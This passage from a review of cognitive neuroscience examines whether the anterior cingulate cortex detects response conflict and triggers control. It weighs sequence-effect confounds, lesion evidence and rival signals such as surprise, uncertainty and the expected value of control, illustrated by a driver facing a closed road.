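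Surgeons sometimes place electrodes in a patient's brain, usually to find the source of epileptic seizures, and some of these electrodes can record from individual nerve cells. Fu and colleagues used such recordings in 2022 to study the ACC and a neighbouring area involved in planning movements. The patients did two tasks, one of them a Stroop task, which together involved three kinds of conflict. Some cells changed their firing when there was conflict, some responded to errors, and some reflected how likely conflict was on the coming trial. Both areas contained a mixture of all these kinds of cells. Some cells responded to conflict in only one task, others in both.

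Some cells signalled conflict after the response, and their activity was related to changes in the estimate of future conflict. Botvinick and colleagues' models use a similar rule, in which each trial adjusts a running average.

The recordings make it hard to explain the imaging results entirely by the duration of activity. They also show that the ACC is not the brain's only conflict detector, because the area next to it contains similar cells. Not all such studies have found these cells. In 2003 Ito and colleagues recorded from the ACC of monkeys that sometimes had to cancel an eye movement, and found cells that responded to errors and rewards but none that signalled conflict. The monkeys' task or their anatomy may explain the difference. Overall, the evidence that the human brain registers conflict is good. The ACC very probably takes part, along with at least one other area, and also registers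 other things.

### Does conflict on one trial strengthen control on the next?

The main behavioural evidence that conflict strengthens control is the congruency sequence effect, in which interference is smaller after an incongruent trial. Many researchers call it the "conflict adaptation effect", as Bugg (2008) notes in *Opposing influences on conflict-driven adaptation in the Eriksen flanker task*. That name assumes the theory's explanation is correct, but memory for the previous trial could produce the same pattern.

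Suppose a flanker task uses only the letters H and S, with one letter on each side of the target. The table shows every row that can follow the congruent row HHH or the incongruent row SHS.

| Previous row | Next row | Change in congruency | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| HHH | HHH | Congruent to congruent | Everything |
| HHH | SSS | Congruent to congruent | Nothing |
| HHH | SHS | Congruent to incongruent | The middle letter |
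| HHH | HSH | Congruent to incongruent | The flankers |
| SHS | SHS | Incongruent to incongruent | Everything |
| SHS | HSH | Incongruent to incongruent | Nothing |
| SHS | HHH | Incongruent to congruent | The middle letter |
| SHS | SSS | Incongruent to congruent | The flankers |

Part of the row repeats whenever congruency changes from one trial to the next, but when congruency stays the same, either the whole row repeats or none of it does. Hommel and colleagues argued in 2004 that this matters because memory briefly links the features of a stimulus with each other and with the response to it, so a repeated feature brings the others to mind. This helps when all the features repeat and does no harm when none do. When only some repeat, the person has to undo the old combination, which takes time.

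Partial repetitions can imitate an adjustment in control. Suppose a congruent row takes 400 milliseconds, incongruent flankers add 60, and a partial repetition adds 20. After a congruent row, another congruent row takes 400 milliseconds and an incongruent one takes 480, a difference of 80. After an incongruent row, a congruent row takes 420 and an incongruent one 460, a difference of 40. Interference has halved, although the participant's attention to the middle letter has not changed.

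Exact repetitions can also speed people up. Mayr and colleagues reported in 2003 that the sequence effect in their flanker task appeared only when the same row came twice in a row. When they prevented repetitions by alternating between horizontal and vertical arrows, the effect disappeared.

Kerns and colleagues (2004), in *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, responded with a Stroop experiment on 23 people. They analysed only trials on which neither the word nor the colour repeated from the previous trial. People were still 56 milliseconds faster on incongruent trials after an incongruent trial than after a congruent one. The previous trial made almost no difference to speed on congruent trials (1.4 milliseconds), perhaps because a matching word gives people little help in the Stroop task.

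Even when repetitions are removed, people can still learn which colour appears most often with each word. Suppose a Stroop task has four colours and half the trials are congruent. In 24 trials with the word RED, the word appears in red 12 times and in each of the other three colours 4 times, so a participant can learn to guess "red" from the word. James Schmidt argued that people rely more on such guesses after one has been right. Since the guess is right on congruent trials, the word has more influence after a congruent trial and less after an incongruent one. This again produces a sequence effect without any response to conflict. In a 2011 study, Schmidt and De Houwer found no sequence effect once they controlled for both repetitions and learned pairings.

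### What remains in stricter experiments

Later experiments deal with both problems by alternating between two sets of stimuli. Caisachana Guevara, Huber and colleagues (2026) explain the method with colours in *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task*. One trial draws its word and colour from red and blue, and the next from yellow and green, so neither the word nor the colour can repeat on consecutive trials. A sequence might be RED in blue, GREEN in green, BLUE in blue, YELLOW in green. RED appears equally often in red and in blue, and never in yellow or green, so the word does not predict which of the trial's two possible colours will appear.

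In their own experiments, people saw a face with a name printed across it and pressed a key to identify the face. The name belonged either to that person or to the other person in the same set. It also appeared briefly before the face, to strengthen the conflict. For comparison, the third experiment used a simpler task in which people judged whether a face was male or female while ignoring the German word for "man" or "woman". This task did not rule out the older problems.

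| Task | People | Face visible for | Congruency effect | Sequence effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify four strangers, one hand | 42 | 0.2 seconds | 48 ms | 8.4 ms, not significant |
| Identify four celebrities, one hand | 51 | 0.2 seconds | 53 ms | 7.6 ms, not significant |
| Judge male or female, two hands | 40 | Up to 1 second | 54 ms | 20.5 ms |
| Identify four strangers, two hands | 40 | Up to 1 second | 56 ms | 16.4 ms |
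| The same, with slightly longer gaps between trials | 40 | 1 second | 90 ms | 12.6 ms |

Conflict slowed people down in every experiment, but the sequence effect was much less consistent. It was absent even when Caisachana Guevara and colleagues combined the data from the first two experiments. It appeared in the last two, after they had shown the faces for longer and split the responses between both hands. They made both changes at once, so they cannot tell which one mattered. The sequence effect also appeared in error rates in the fourth experiment, but not in the fifth.

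The effect also differed greatly between people. In the fourth experiment, its standard deviation was 39.9 milliseconds, more than twice the average effect. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the participants would have shown no effect or a reversed one. Much of this spread is probably measurement noise, since each score is a difference between differences. But the spread still makes the sequence effect a poor measure of how well a particular person adjusts control.

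Earlier face-word experiments without these precautions found that the effect faded when the gap between trials exceeded about three seconds. Caisachana Guevara and colleagues found no sign of this with gaps of up to five seconds. One explanation is that short-lived memories of the previous trial produced part of the earlier effect, and that adjustments in control last longer. Their test was weak, though, because they had to divide a small effect among as many as eight gaps.

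A small adjustment therefore seems to remain when memory for particular stimuli cannot explain it. In the strict experiments that found it, the adjustment was 13 to 16 milliseconds, much smaller than the difference Kerns and colleagues reported, although the tasks were too different for an exact comparison.

### From the ACC to the prefrontal cortex

If conflict drives control, ACC activity on one trial should predict brain activity and behaviour on the next. Kerns and colleagues tested this with brain scans. ACC activity was lower on the second of two incongruent trials, as in the 1999 flanker experiment. People tended to respond faster on an incongruent trial if ACC activity had been high on the incongruent trial before it, and to slow down more after a mistake if ACC activity had been high during the mistake.

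ACC activity also predicted how active an area of the right lateral prefrontal cortex would be on the next trial. This area was more active on trials where people had adjusted most after a conflict. Its relationship with the ACC remained after Kerns and colleagues subtracted what both areas shared with an area in the left temporal lobe, so a general change in brain activity or alertness is unlikely to explain it.

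This is the most direct imaging evidence for the whole loop, but it is correlational. Kerns and colleagues acknowledge that another area could influence both the ACC and the prefrontal cortex. They also had no evidence on how a signal from the ACC would change control.

Caisachana Guevara and colleagues knew of no fMRI study that had used the Stroop task under the strictest conditions, with a design that prevented both repetitions and learned pairings. Detecting smaller and more variable effects would require more participants than most early imaging studies had.

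People may also adjust control because they expect conflict. *The heterogeneous world of congruency sequence effects*, a 2014 review, points out that Gratton, Coles and Donchin, who first reported the sequence effect, also found a similar pattern with cues indicating which kind of trial was likely to come next. They suggested that people treat the previous trial as such a cue. In a later fMRI study of a Stroop-like task, cues changed both behaviour and ACC activity much as the previous trial does. In an EEG study, the N2 was smaller when a cue had signalled conflict in advance.

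Expectation and conflict monitoring are compatible, because past conflict is one reason to expect more of it. But a person who has been warned can strengthen control before any conflict occurs, so researchers cannot tell from stronger control alone whether expectation or conflict monitoring caused it.

### When the ACC is damaged

Studies of brain damage can show whether control depends on the ACC. If conflict monitoring happens only in that region, people who have lost the ACC should no longer adjust to conflict, even if they can still follow the instructions.

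Fellows and Farah tested whether control depends on the ACC in a 2005 study of four patients whose damage included its upper part. The patients showed normal interference in the Stroop task, performed normally on a go/no-go task, and slowed down after mistakes as healthy people do. The sample was small, and healthy parts of the patients' brains may have taken over some of the work. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with a theory in which conflict can trigger control only through the ACC.

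Other small studies have disagreed with one another. Ochsner and colleagues (2001), who tested a psychiatric patient before and after surgery on the ACC, already described the evidence from brain damage as equivocal. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* (Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues, 2024) lists several later studies with conflicting results. In one, among 15 patients who had surgery on both sides of the ACC, those with larger lesions did worse on the Stroop task. In another, 16 patients with ACC damage did no worse than 15 without it.

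Cipolotti and colleagues then studied a much larger group of 176 patients with damage in various parts of the brain. Patients with damage to the left frontal lobe did worse on the Stroop task than those with damage to the right frontal lobe or to areas further back. A statistical map linked poor performance to the left lateral frontal cortex and nearby temporal areas, but not to the ACC. Adding ACC damage to a model based on the other areas did not improve its predictions.

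Strokes seldom damage the ACC, so a study can miss its contribution by having too few patients with damage there. Cipolotti and colleagues checked for this with a second task, in which patients listed words beginning with S. Performance on that task did depend on areas on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, including part of the ACC, so their sample could reveal effects of damage there.

They conclude that dealing with conflict does not depend on the ACC, and they doubt that conflict drives control at all. Their data support a narrower conclusion. They measured overall Stroop performance, but in Botvinick and colleagues' models the instructions alone provide enough control to name most colours correctly. Losing the conflict monitor would mainly affect how control changes from trial to trial, which an overall score might barely show. The word-listing result is also less damaging to the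 theory than it looks, because Botvinick and colleagues had given that task as an example of conflict between possible answers. The result could equally mean that patients with ACC damage have trouble getting started.

Two studies that did look at trial-to-trial changes supported the theory. In 2007 di Pellegrino and colleagues tested patients with damage to the front part of the ACC on the Simon task, in which people respond to a feature such as colour and ignore where the stimulus appears. Healthy people and patients with damage elsewhere showed less interference after an incongruent trial, but the patients with ACC damage did not. The repetition problem also applies to the usual Simon task, because it has only two stimuli in two positions.

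Sheth and colleagues (2012) studied patients who had surgery on the ACC to treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Recordings during the operation showed that the activity of individual ACC cells depended on the difficulty of both the current trial and the previous one. Before the operation, patients responded faster when a trial was about as difficult as the one before it than when the difficulty changed. This adjustment disappeared after surgeons destroyed a small part of the ACC.

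The same patients did the task before and after surgery, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. But there were few of them, they had a serious psychiatric illness, and repetitions can also produce the pattern that disappeared. A stronger test would combine surgery or temporary disruption of the ACC with two alternating sets of stimuli.

The evidence that the brain registers conflict is stronger than the evidence that conflict drives control. People probably do adjust after conflict, but the adjustment is small when studies rule out effects of memory for the previous trial, and researchers have not shown that it always depends on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). Nearly all the evidence also comes from tasks in which researchers told people in advance which habit to resist.

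## What else might the brain use to tell that a habit no longer fits?

Outside the laboratory, people usually have to find out for themselves which habit to resist. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (Vriens, Vassena and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking a different route to work because of roadworks. Suppose a driver has gone straight on at the same junction every morning for years, and today roadworks have blocked the road half a mile further on. The junction will produce conflict only if something there also activates the response of turning off.

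Researchers have proposed several signals other than conflict that the brain could use to detect that a habit no longer fits. Many of their theories concern the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC), which responds to so many things that Ebitz and Hayden (2016) called it a Rorschach test for neuroscientists. Some of these theories try to replace conflict monitoring, while others keep conflict as one signal among several.

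### Outcomes that are worse than expected

Holroyd and Coles (2002), in *The Neural Basis of Human Error Processing*, proposed that the error-related negativity (ERN) appears when the brain first detects that events are going worse than expected. They borrowed their formula from a method for training computers by trial and error:

δ(*t*) = *r*(*t*) + γ*V*(*t*) − *V*(*t* − 1)

*V* is the total reward expected from that moment on, and *r* is any reward or penalty that has just arrived. The constant γ can reduce the weight of later rewards, but Holroyd and Coles set it to 1, so later rewards count in full. A negative δ means that prospects have worsened.

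Suppose a person expects to gain 0.8 units on a trial but presses a button that always takes away 1 unit. Once the person has learned this, the prediction error δ when they press the button is 0 + (−1) − 0.8 = −1.8. When the penalty arrives, δ is −1 + 0 − (−1) = 0, because the person already expected it. With learning, the signal moves from the bad outcome to the earliest event that predicts it.

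Dopamine cells in monkeys behave similarly. They fire when an unexpected reward arrives, and later at the cue that predicts it. If the reward then fails to come, they fire less than usual. Holroyd and Coles suggest that this drop in dopamine releases cells in the ACC from inhibition and so produces the ERN. In their theory, the ACC uses the signal to learn which of several competing systems should control movement.

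They tested the idea on 15 people, who saw pictures and pressed one of two buttons. A second after each picture appeared, a signal told them whether they had won or lost a cent. For some pictures one button was always right, while for others the result was random. When the result was random, the ERN came after the feedback (4.1 microvolts, against 0.4 after the press). When people could learn the right button, it came mostly after the press (6.4 microvolts, against 1.5 after the feedback), and the gap between the two grew from 2.1 microvolts in the first ten trials of a block to 7.8 in the last ten.

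The model did less well with pictures that always led to a win or always led to a loss, whichever button people pressed. Because the picture alone determined the result, the simulated ERN almost disappeared by the end of a block, but in people it was still 3.1 microvolts after the press and 1.5 microvolts after the feedback.

Botvinick and colleagues recognised that conflict does not easily explain a response to feedback. In a 1997 experiment by Miltner and colleagues, people pressed a button when they thought a second had passed. A signal that they had misjudged the time produced an ERN, even though the signal came some time after the press.

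Shima and Tanji (1998) studied something closer to overriding a habit, in monkeys. When a movement began to bring less reward, some cells near the ACC changed their activity as the monkey prepared to switch to another movement. After the researchers silenced the area with a drug, the monkeys no longer switched.

The link to dopamine is less secure. A 2023 review, *Updating the relationship of the Ne/ERN to task-related behavior*, describes the evidence for it as mixed. It also reports that many researchers now interpret the potential after feedback as a response to reward that is absent after negative feedback. If so, the potentials after a mistaken press and after negative feedback may not come from a common error signal.

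### The likelihood of making an error

A person who has often gone wrong in a particular situation could learn to be careful there. Joshua Brown and Todd Braver proposed in 2005 that the ACC learns the probability of an error given the current cue, *P*(error | cue). Washington University in St. Louis' *Brain region learns to anticipate risk, provides early warnings* describes their experiment.

People saw a blue or white dash that turned into an arrow, and they pressed a button to show which way it pointed. On some trials a larger second arrow meant they had to press the opposite button. Brown and Braver adjusted the delay before the second arrow until people made errors on about 50 percent of these trials after a blue dash and 4 percent after a white one. Nobody told the participants what the colours meant.

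The ACC gradually became more active after blue dashes than after white ones, even in people who were largely unaware of the difference. The important comparison used correct trials with no second arrow, so there was neither a mistake nor an instruction to switch. Brown and Braver's computer model had predicted this result before they scanned anyone, while a model of conflict monitoring had not.

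Others have had difficulty finding the effect. Nieuwenhuis and colleagues (2007) ran two imaging experiments and one EEG experiment. All three showed the usual responses to errors and conflict, but none showed a larger response to cues that predicted more errors.

Evidence from brain damage gives the idea some support. *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role in rapid error* (Modirrousta and Fellows, 2008) compared five patients with damage to this region with 19 healthy people. The patients slowed down after errors as usual and corrected them about as accurately, but took longer to correct them. They were also worse at predicting how likely they were to make an error before they responded. With so few patients, the study shows more about what the region can contribute than about how it normally works.

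Such a signal could warn a person before any response has become active, but only if the person has already made errors in similar circumstances. The driver has made none at this junction, because going straight on has worked for years.

### Surprise, whether good or bad

Errors are usually rare in experiments, so they are unexpected as well as unwanted. Alexander and Brown (2011), in *Medial prefrontal cortex as an action-outcome predictor*, argue that the ACC and neighbouring areas respond mainly to the unexpectedness. In their model, these areas predict several possible outcomes at once and signal when a predicted outcome fails to occur:

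ωᴺ = Σᵢ max(*V*ᵢ − *O*ᵢ, 0)

*V*ᵢ is the predicted probability of outcome *i*. *O*ᵢ is 1 if that outcome occurs and 0 if it does not. The formula adds up only the positive differences, which are the predicted probabilities of the outcomes that did not occur. Here are its values for a task with two possible outcomes, a correct response and an error.

| Predicted chance of being correct | Surprise after a correct response | Surprise after an error |
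|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When errors are common, a correct response is more surprising than an error. Alexander and Brown showed this reversal in a simulated flanker task with an error rate of 70 percent, and Jessup, Busemeyer and Brown reported a similar reversal in the human ACC in 2010. The reversal is hard to explain by conflict, which should be higher after a mistake than after a correct response.

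The model also explains the usual conflict results differently. An incongruent flanker row leads it to predict two responses, and the sum of the predictions is larger than for a congruent row. In one experiment that Alexander and Brown describe, people sometimes had to make both responses at once. The same part of the ACC was about as active then as when they had to choose one. Pressing two buttons together may still cause some interference, but the result fits a count of predicted responses at least as well as it fits conflict.

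Alexander and Brown fitted the model's seven free parameters to ten measurements of speed and accuracy from one task. They reused these values in most of the other simulations and did not adjust them to fit brain data. The simulations mostly match the direction of effects in the brain but do not predict their exact size.

Surprise covers several situations that conflict does not, such as a reward that does not arrive or feedback that comes at the wrong moment. *A general role for medial prefrontal cortex in event prediction* (Alexander and Brown, 2014) extends the model to predict events that the person's own actions did not cause, such as the roadworks in the driver's case.

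But surprise alone does not show that a habit is wrong. An unusually empty road may also surprise the driver, yet going straight on is still a good choice. The 2011 model treats a rare surprise as probable noise. It divides the learning rate by one plus the amount of surprise, so an error with a predicted probability of 5 percent roughly halves the rate for that prediction. After one blocked road, the driver would be slow to expect another.

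### Bad luck or a changed world?

Treating a rare surprise as noise is sensible in a stable world but a mistake if the world has just changed. Angela Yu and Peter Dayan's *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005) therefore distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a familiar cue. Unexpected uncertainty is the estimated probability that the cue's relationship to events has changed. The paper links the first to the chemical messenger acetylcholine and the second to noradrenaline.

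The same failure means more when it comes from a reliable cue. Three failures in a row would happen by chance about once in 8,000 sets of three if a cue is right 95 percent of the time, but about once in 16 if it is right 60 percent of the time. In Yu and Dayan's simplified model, a person gives up the old rule when

unexpected uncertainty > expected uncertainty / (0.5 + expected uncertainty)

This threshold is about 0.09 for a cue that is wrong 5 percent of the time and about 0.44 for one that is wrong 40 percent of the time, so the person tolerates more failures with the less reliable cue before concluding that something has changed.

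Yu and Dayan compared their simulations only with earlier experiments. In one, Devauges and Sara (1990) trained rats to navigate a maze by location, then changed the maze so that the rats had to follow visual cues. Rats given a drug that increases noradrenaline learned the new rule faster. The model behaved similarly when Yu and Dayan increased its signal of unexpected uncertainty. The drug probably had other effects, such as making the rats more alert, so the experiment does not establish what noradrenaline represents.

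Behrens and colleagues (2007) studied volatility, which is how often the world changes. It affects how much a person should learn from one result. A standard rule for learning from a result is

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose the driver expects a journey of 20 minutes and it takes 50. With α at 0.1, the new estimate is 23 minutes, and with α at 0.5, it is 35. A low rate is better when long journeys are usually bad luck, and a high rate is better when conditions change often.

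Behrens and colleagues had people choose repeatedly between two options. In one part of the experiment, one option was right on 75 percent of trials, and in another part, the better option changed every 30 or 40 trials. People learned faster when changes were frequent, and activity in the ACC followed the estimated volatility. Alexander and Brown point out that this activity was also higher in people who learned faster.

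Volatility can be high when there is no conflict, because it depends on the history of results. However, these data do not show that the ACC calculates volatility. Alexander and Brown simulated a similar task and found more surprise in the volatile part because each change made the model's predictions wrong. The brain might use these repeated surprises directly, without separately estimating how often the world changes.

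*Foundations of Human Reasoning in the Prefrontal Cortex* (Donoso, Collins and Koechlin, 2014) proposed that people track whether their current strategy still works. Participants learned by trial and error which button to press for each of several numbers. The correct combinations changed without warning and sometimes changed back. In the model that best explained their choices, people kept a strategy as long as it was more likely than not to be reliable. When it no longer was, they returned to a familiar strategy that seemed reliable or, if there was none, began to build a new one.

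The calculation can be illustrated with only two possibilities, that the strategy still works or that it does not. If *R* is its current reliability, then after an outcome

new *R* = *R* × *P*₁ / (*R* × *P*₁ + (1 − *R*) × *P*₂)

*P*₁ is the probability of that outcome if the strategy still works, and *P*₂ is the probability if it does not. Suppose the driver starts with a reliability of 0.9 for the usual route. A slow journey might have a probability of 0.2 if the route is still good and 0.5 if it is not, so it lowers the reliability only to 0.78. For a blocked road, the probabilities might be 0.02 and 0.5. The reliability then falls to 0.26, so the driver should look for another route.

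Brain scans linked the reliability of the current strategy to the lower inner part of the frontal lobes, and the rejection of that strategy to the ACC. A later review, *Computational models of adaptive behavior and prefrontal cortex*, gives a similar account. It presents evidence that this lower inner area learns which outcomes to expect from an action, and argues that these predictions are critical for judging whether a strategy is reliable.

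Tracking reliability is more useful than monitoring conflict for the last step of an override, finding a replacement. In the model by Donoso and colleagues, people also monitor a few alternatives, so they may already know what to do when the current strategy fails.

### Choosing between habit and planning

A person can decide whether to go straight on by relying on past results or by imagining what will happen. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan (2005) proposed that the brain does both, in *Uncertainty-Based Competition Between Prefrontal and Dorsolateral Striatal Systems for Behavioral Control*. The habit system stores a single value for each action, based on how well it has worked. The planning system predicts each step and the value of its result. Each system also estimates how uncertain its answer is, and the one with less uncertainty controls the action:

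use planning if variance of planned value < variance of habitual value

The habit system needs a lot of experience before its values become accurate. Planning makes better use of limited experience, but each imagined step can add error. So planning usually has the advantage early in training, and habit does later.

Daw, Niv and Dayan used this rule to simulate experiments in which rats press a lever for food they no longer want. After moderate training, the planning system controls the simulated rat's behavior, and the rat presses less. After long training, the habit system takes control and the rat keeps pressing. Real rats often show the same pattern. They also tend to remain sensitive to the food's value when they must choose between two actions that earn different foods. In the model, this happens because the habit system needs more experience to learn a more complicated task.

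This rule can give control to the planning system without any conflict or failure, for example when a person has just moved to a new town. It is much less useful for detecting that an old habit has become wrong. When the food loses its value, the planning system adjusts immediately, but the habit system has no new experience of pressing the lever, so its stored value and low uncertainty stay the same and it remains in control. Because the rule compares how certain the two systems are, a large disagreement between them does not by itself change which one controls behavior.

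### Is control worth its cost?

Even a person who knows that a habit might be wrong may not think it worth the effort to intervene. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, propose that the ACC estimates how much a person would gain from control and subtracts what it would cost:

EVC(*signal*, *state*) = Σᵢ *P*(outcomeᵢ | *signal*, *state*) × value(outcomeᵢ) − cost(*signal*)

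The *signal* specifies what to control, such as colour naming, and how strongly. The *state* includes the surroundings and the person's own condition. The value of an outcome includes any immediate reward and the value of what the person can expect afterwards, which counts for less. The person should choose the signal with the highest total.

The cost represents the effort of control, and stronger control takes more effort. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided demanding tasks and sometimes gave up a reward to do so.

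Some invented numbers for a Stroop task illustrate this. Suppose four levels of control take effort worth 0, 1, 3 and 6 cents. On an ordinary trial, they give a 50, 80, 92 and 96 percent chance of naming the colour correctly. On a hard trial, the chances are 20, 45, 75 and 85 percent, and on a nearly impossible one they are 20, 22, 26 and 30 percent. The table shows the expected value of each level in cents, assuming that a mistake earns nothing and later trials do not matter.

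| Control | Ordinary trial, 10-cent reward | Ordinary trial, 50-cent reward | Hard trial, 10-cent reward | Nearly impossible trial, 10-cent reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 25.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Low | 7.0 | 39.0 | 3.5 | 1.2 |
| Medium | 6.2 | 43.0 | 4.5 | −0.4 |
| High | 3.6 | 42.0 | 2.5 | −3.0 |

Low control is best on the ordinary trial with a small reward. A larger reward or a harder trial makes medium control worthwhile. On the nearly impossible trial, the person should make no effort, even though the word and the colour may conflict strongly. Conflict monitoring alone would increase control there.

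In this theory, conflict is still one of several signs that control should change. Unexpected cues can also show that a person should switch tasks. The theory therefore covers how people choose what to control, whereas in Botvinick and colleagues' simulations the instructions determined this.

Some imaging evidence fits the theory. In a 2009 experiment by Kouneiher and colleagues, people followed rules about letters, and the ACC was more active when the rewards were larger and when the rules were more demanding. However, when Sheth and colleagues recorded from individual ACC cells, they found more activity when an incongruent trial followed another incongruent one, the opposite of the earlier imaging results. Shenhav and colleagues suggest that the scans reflect conflict monitoring, while the cell recordings reflect the choice of how much control to apply. They acknowledge that they cannot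 explain why the two methods would reveal different functions. Since the theory allows for both patterns, neither is strong evidence for it.

The expected value of control also depends on what the person already knows. If the driver doesn't suspect that the road ahead is blocked, the estimated benefit of thinking about the route will be close to zero.

### Joining surprise, value and control

A person can learn when control is worthwhile by trying different amounts of it. Vriens and colleagues simulate this with a model called the Reinforcement Meta-Learner. One part of the model chooses actions, and another chooses how much "boost" to apply, which improves performance but carries a penalty. After each outcome, the model compares the result with its prediction and updates the expected value of both choices. Boost also affects how the model learns, which is why they call the process meta-learning.

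Vriens and colleagues built their model because each earlier theory did not explain some of the evidence. The expected value of control does not include a response to surprise. Theories based on surprise do not explain why the ACC becomes more active in difficult tasks where surprise stays the same. They therefore tested their model on three tasks, keeping its settings the same as in earlier work.

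In the first task, people quickly chose the better of two options. ACC activity in the original experiment followed a W shape as the difference in value went from strongly favouring one option, through zero, to strongly favouring the other. The model produced this shape by adding expected value, which was highest when the choice was easy, to boost, which was highest when it was hard. Alexander and Brown's surprise model fits the same data equally well, so the results of this task don't favour either model.

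The memory task is more informative. People had to remember one, four, six or eight words and then say whether a test word was among them. ACC activity rose with the number of words, and so did the boost in the model. The model's accuracy averaged about 87 percent and did not differ reliably between the four list lengths. Its surprise showed no upward trend either, so surprise alone could not explain the increase in ACC activity.

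The third task most resembles overriding a habit. On each trial, the model could accept the gamble on offer or search for a better one. It had a built-in bias toward accepting, because people tend to accept, and boost weakened that bias. Boost was highest when accepting and searching had similar values, which is also when the human ACC was most active.

Vriens and colleagues point out that nobody has yet replicated the W-shaped result, and that there is no direct evidence for the roles they give to two groups of cells in the brainstem. Their model also moves in coarse steps, so it reveals little about the timing of ACC activity. None of the three simulations tested whether the model would abandon a well-practised action after the world changed, because either the values of the options stayed the same after training or there were no values to learn in advance.

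### The closed road

The table shows how each signal would probably respond, according to the formulas, on the first morning that the driver's usual road is blocked half a mile beyond the junction. Much depends on whether the junction has a warning sign and whether the driver reads it.

| Signal | At the junction, no sign | At the junction, after reading a sign | At the barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
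| Conflict | None | Rises if the sign activates turning off | Rises only if several ways out compete |
| Worse than expected | None | Appears if such signs have meant delays before | Appears |
| Likelihood of error | Low | Rises if the driver has gone wrong after such signs | Rises for future trips |
| Surprise | None | Appears, because the sign is new | Appears, because the open road is missing |
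| Unexpected uncertainty | Low | Rises | Rises sharply |
| Volatility | Low | Hardly changes | Rises slightly |
| Reliability of the usual route | High | Falls | Falls sharply |
| Uncertainty of habit compared with planning | Favours habit | Probably still favours habit | Changes little after one failure |
| Expected value of control | Low | Rises | Rises |
| Boost in the Reinforcement Meta-Learner | Low | Rises if boost has paid off after such signs | Surprise changes the value of boost for later trips |

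Without a sign, none of the signals would stop the driver from going straight on. The junction looks the same as always, and everything the driver has learned about it supports taking the usual route. Surprise, the worse-than-expected signal and the fall in reliability occur only when the driver reaches the barrier and has to turn round.

A sign allows most of the signals to appear before the turn, but only if the driver reads it and connects it with the route. Someone who has never come across a closed road may find the sign surprising without expecting a delay. Even with a sign, volatility would hardly help on the first morning, because one closure is little evidence that the roads change often. The comparison between habit and planning may not help either, because the planning system can include the closure at once, but the habit system's estimates still carry little uncertainty after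 years of successful journeys.

By the second morning, the driver has met the barrier once, and the junction itself can act as a warning. Whether that is enough to change the driver's route depends on how much the driver learned from the first failure. Suppose the blocked journey took 50 minutes instead of the usual 20, and another route takes 25. With a learning rate of 0.1, the habit system's estimate for the usual route rises to only 23 minutes, so the system still favours going straight on. With a rate of 0.5, the estimate rises to 35 minutes, and the driver turns off.

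## Can a habit be wrong without producing any conflict?

If the junction has no warning sign, the driver heading for the closed road has only one active response, going straight on. In the conflict-monitoring model, a response with no active competitor produces no conflict, even if it is wrong. A conflict monitor would therefore register the same amount of conflict as on a morning when the road was open.

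The formula for energy implies that a habit can be wrong without producing any conflict, though Botvinick and colleagues did not draw this inference themselves. When two responses are joined by a connection of −1, energy is twice the product of their activations, so it is zero whenever the right response is inactive, however strong the habit is. The formula includes activations and connection strengths, but not which response is correct.

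Everyday habits can easily be wrong without producing conflict. Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) review evidence that places, times of day and preceding actions trigger habits directly, even when no goal is active. Without an active goal, nothing may activate a response that conflicts with the habit.

### How control relaxes when there is no conflict

If a trial produces no conflict, the feedback rule reduces to *C*(*t* + 1) = λ*C*(*t*) + (1 − λ)β. After *n* such trials in a row, the strength of control is

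*C*ₙ = β + λⁿ(*C*₀ − β)

where *C*₀ is the starting value. In the flanker simulation, λ was 0.5 and β was 1.08, so each trial without conflict halves the remaining distance to 1.08. The table starts from the tightest focus that the simulation allowed, with all the input going to the middle letter.

| Trials without conflict | Input to the middle letter | Input to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.00 |
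| 1 | 2.04 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 1.56 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 1.08 | 0.96 |

Completely unfocused attention would give each position 1.00, so ten trials remove nearly all of the focus.

In the simulation of choosing between two lines, conflict reduced readiness to respond. Without conflict, readiness rose to its maximum of 0.5. Over 50,000 simulated trials, the model was faster but less accurate after periods of low conflict than after periods of high conflict.

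Relaxing control when conflict is low usually makes sense, because low conflict usually means that the habit is working. But control also relaxes when the habit is wrong and produces no conflict. The simulations did not test whether this effect builds up over days. If it does, each uneventful morning would leave the driver slightly less prepared for a road closure.

### What would change this result

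Other measures of conflict would not help much. Botvinick and colleagues describe one by Schneider and Detweiler that treats the messages reaching a part of the system as arrows and adds them. Arrows that point in different directions partly cancel out, so a short total indicates conflict. Another measure uses the activity of the strongest response, which in some networks represents the probability that the response is right. A strong habit with no competitor would produce a long arrow on the first measure and high activity on the second, so neither would indicate conflict.

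In the Stroop model, responses have some activity even at rest, so the energy is never exactly zero. Suppose the habit has an activation of 0.8 and the right response is resting at 0.1. The energy is then 0.16. It would also be 0.16 if the habit were right and the other response wrong, so a monitor still could not detect the error.

The Stroop simulation also set a minimum for control. The input to the colour-naming unit could vary only between 0.5 and 1, so a long run without conflict could weaken the goal but not remove it. This minimum could help a person who has the right goal, because even a weak goal may activate the right response.

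The most important assumption is that the brain measures conflict only between responses. Botvinick and colleagues assumed this in their simulations but left open whether it is true. In a 1979 experiment by Eriksen and Schultz, people moved a lever the same way for T and W, yet responded more slowly to TWT than to TTT. Both letters called for the same response, so the delay probably came from an earlier stage, such as identifying the letters.

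Several imaging studies of the Stroop task also found more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) when a word matched its ink colour than when the word was neutral. Colour words may have tempted people to read instead of naming the colour. Reading and colour naming would then have conflicted even though both gave the same answer.

A monitor that covered these earlier stages could catch some errors before the right response became active. On Fifth Avenue, for example, the thought "this is America" might have conflicted with Churchill's routine for crossing an English street. But the thought would have had to be active when he looked left, and his own account suggests it was not.

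### Errors that people do not notice

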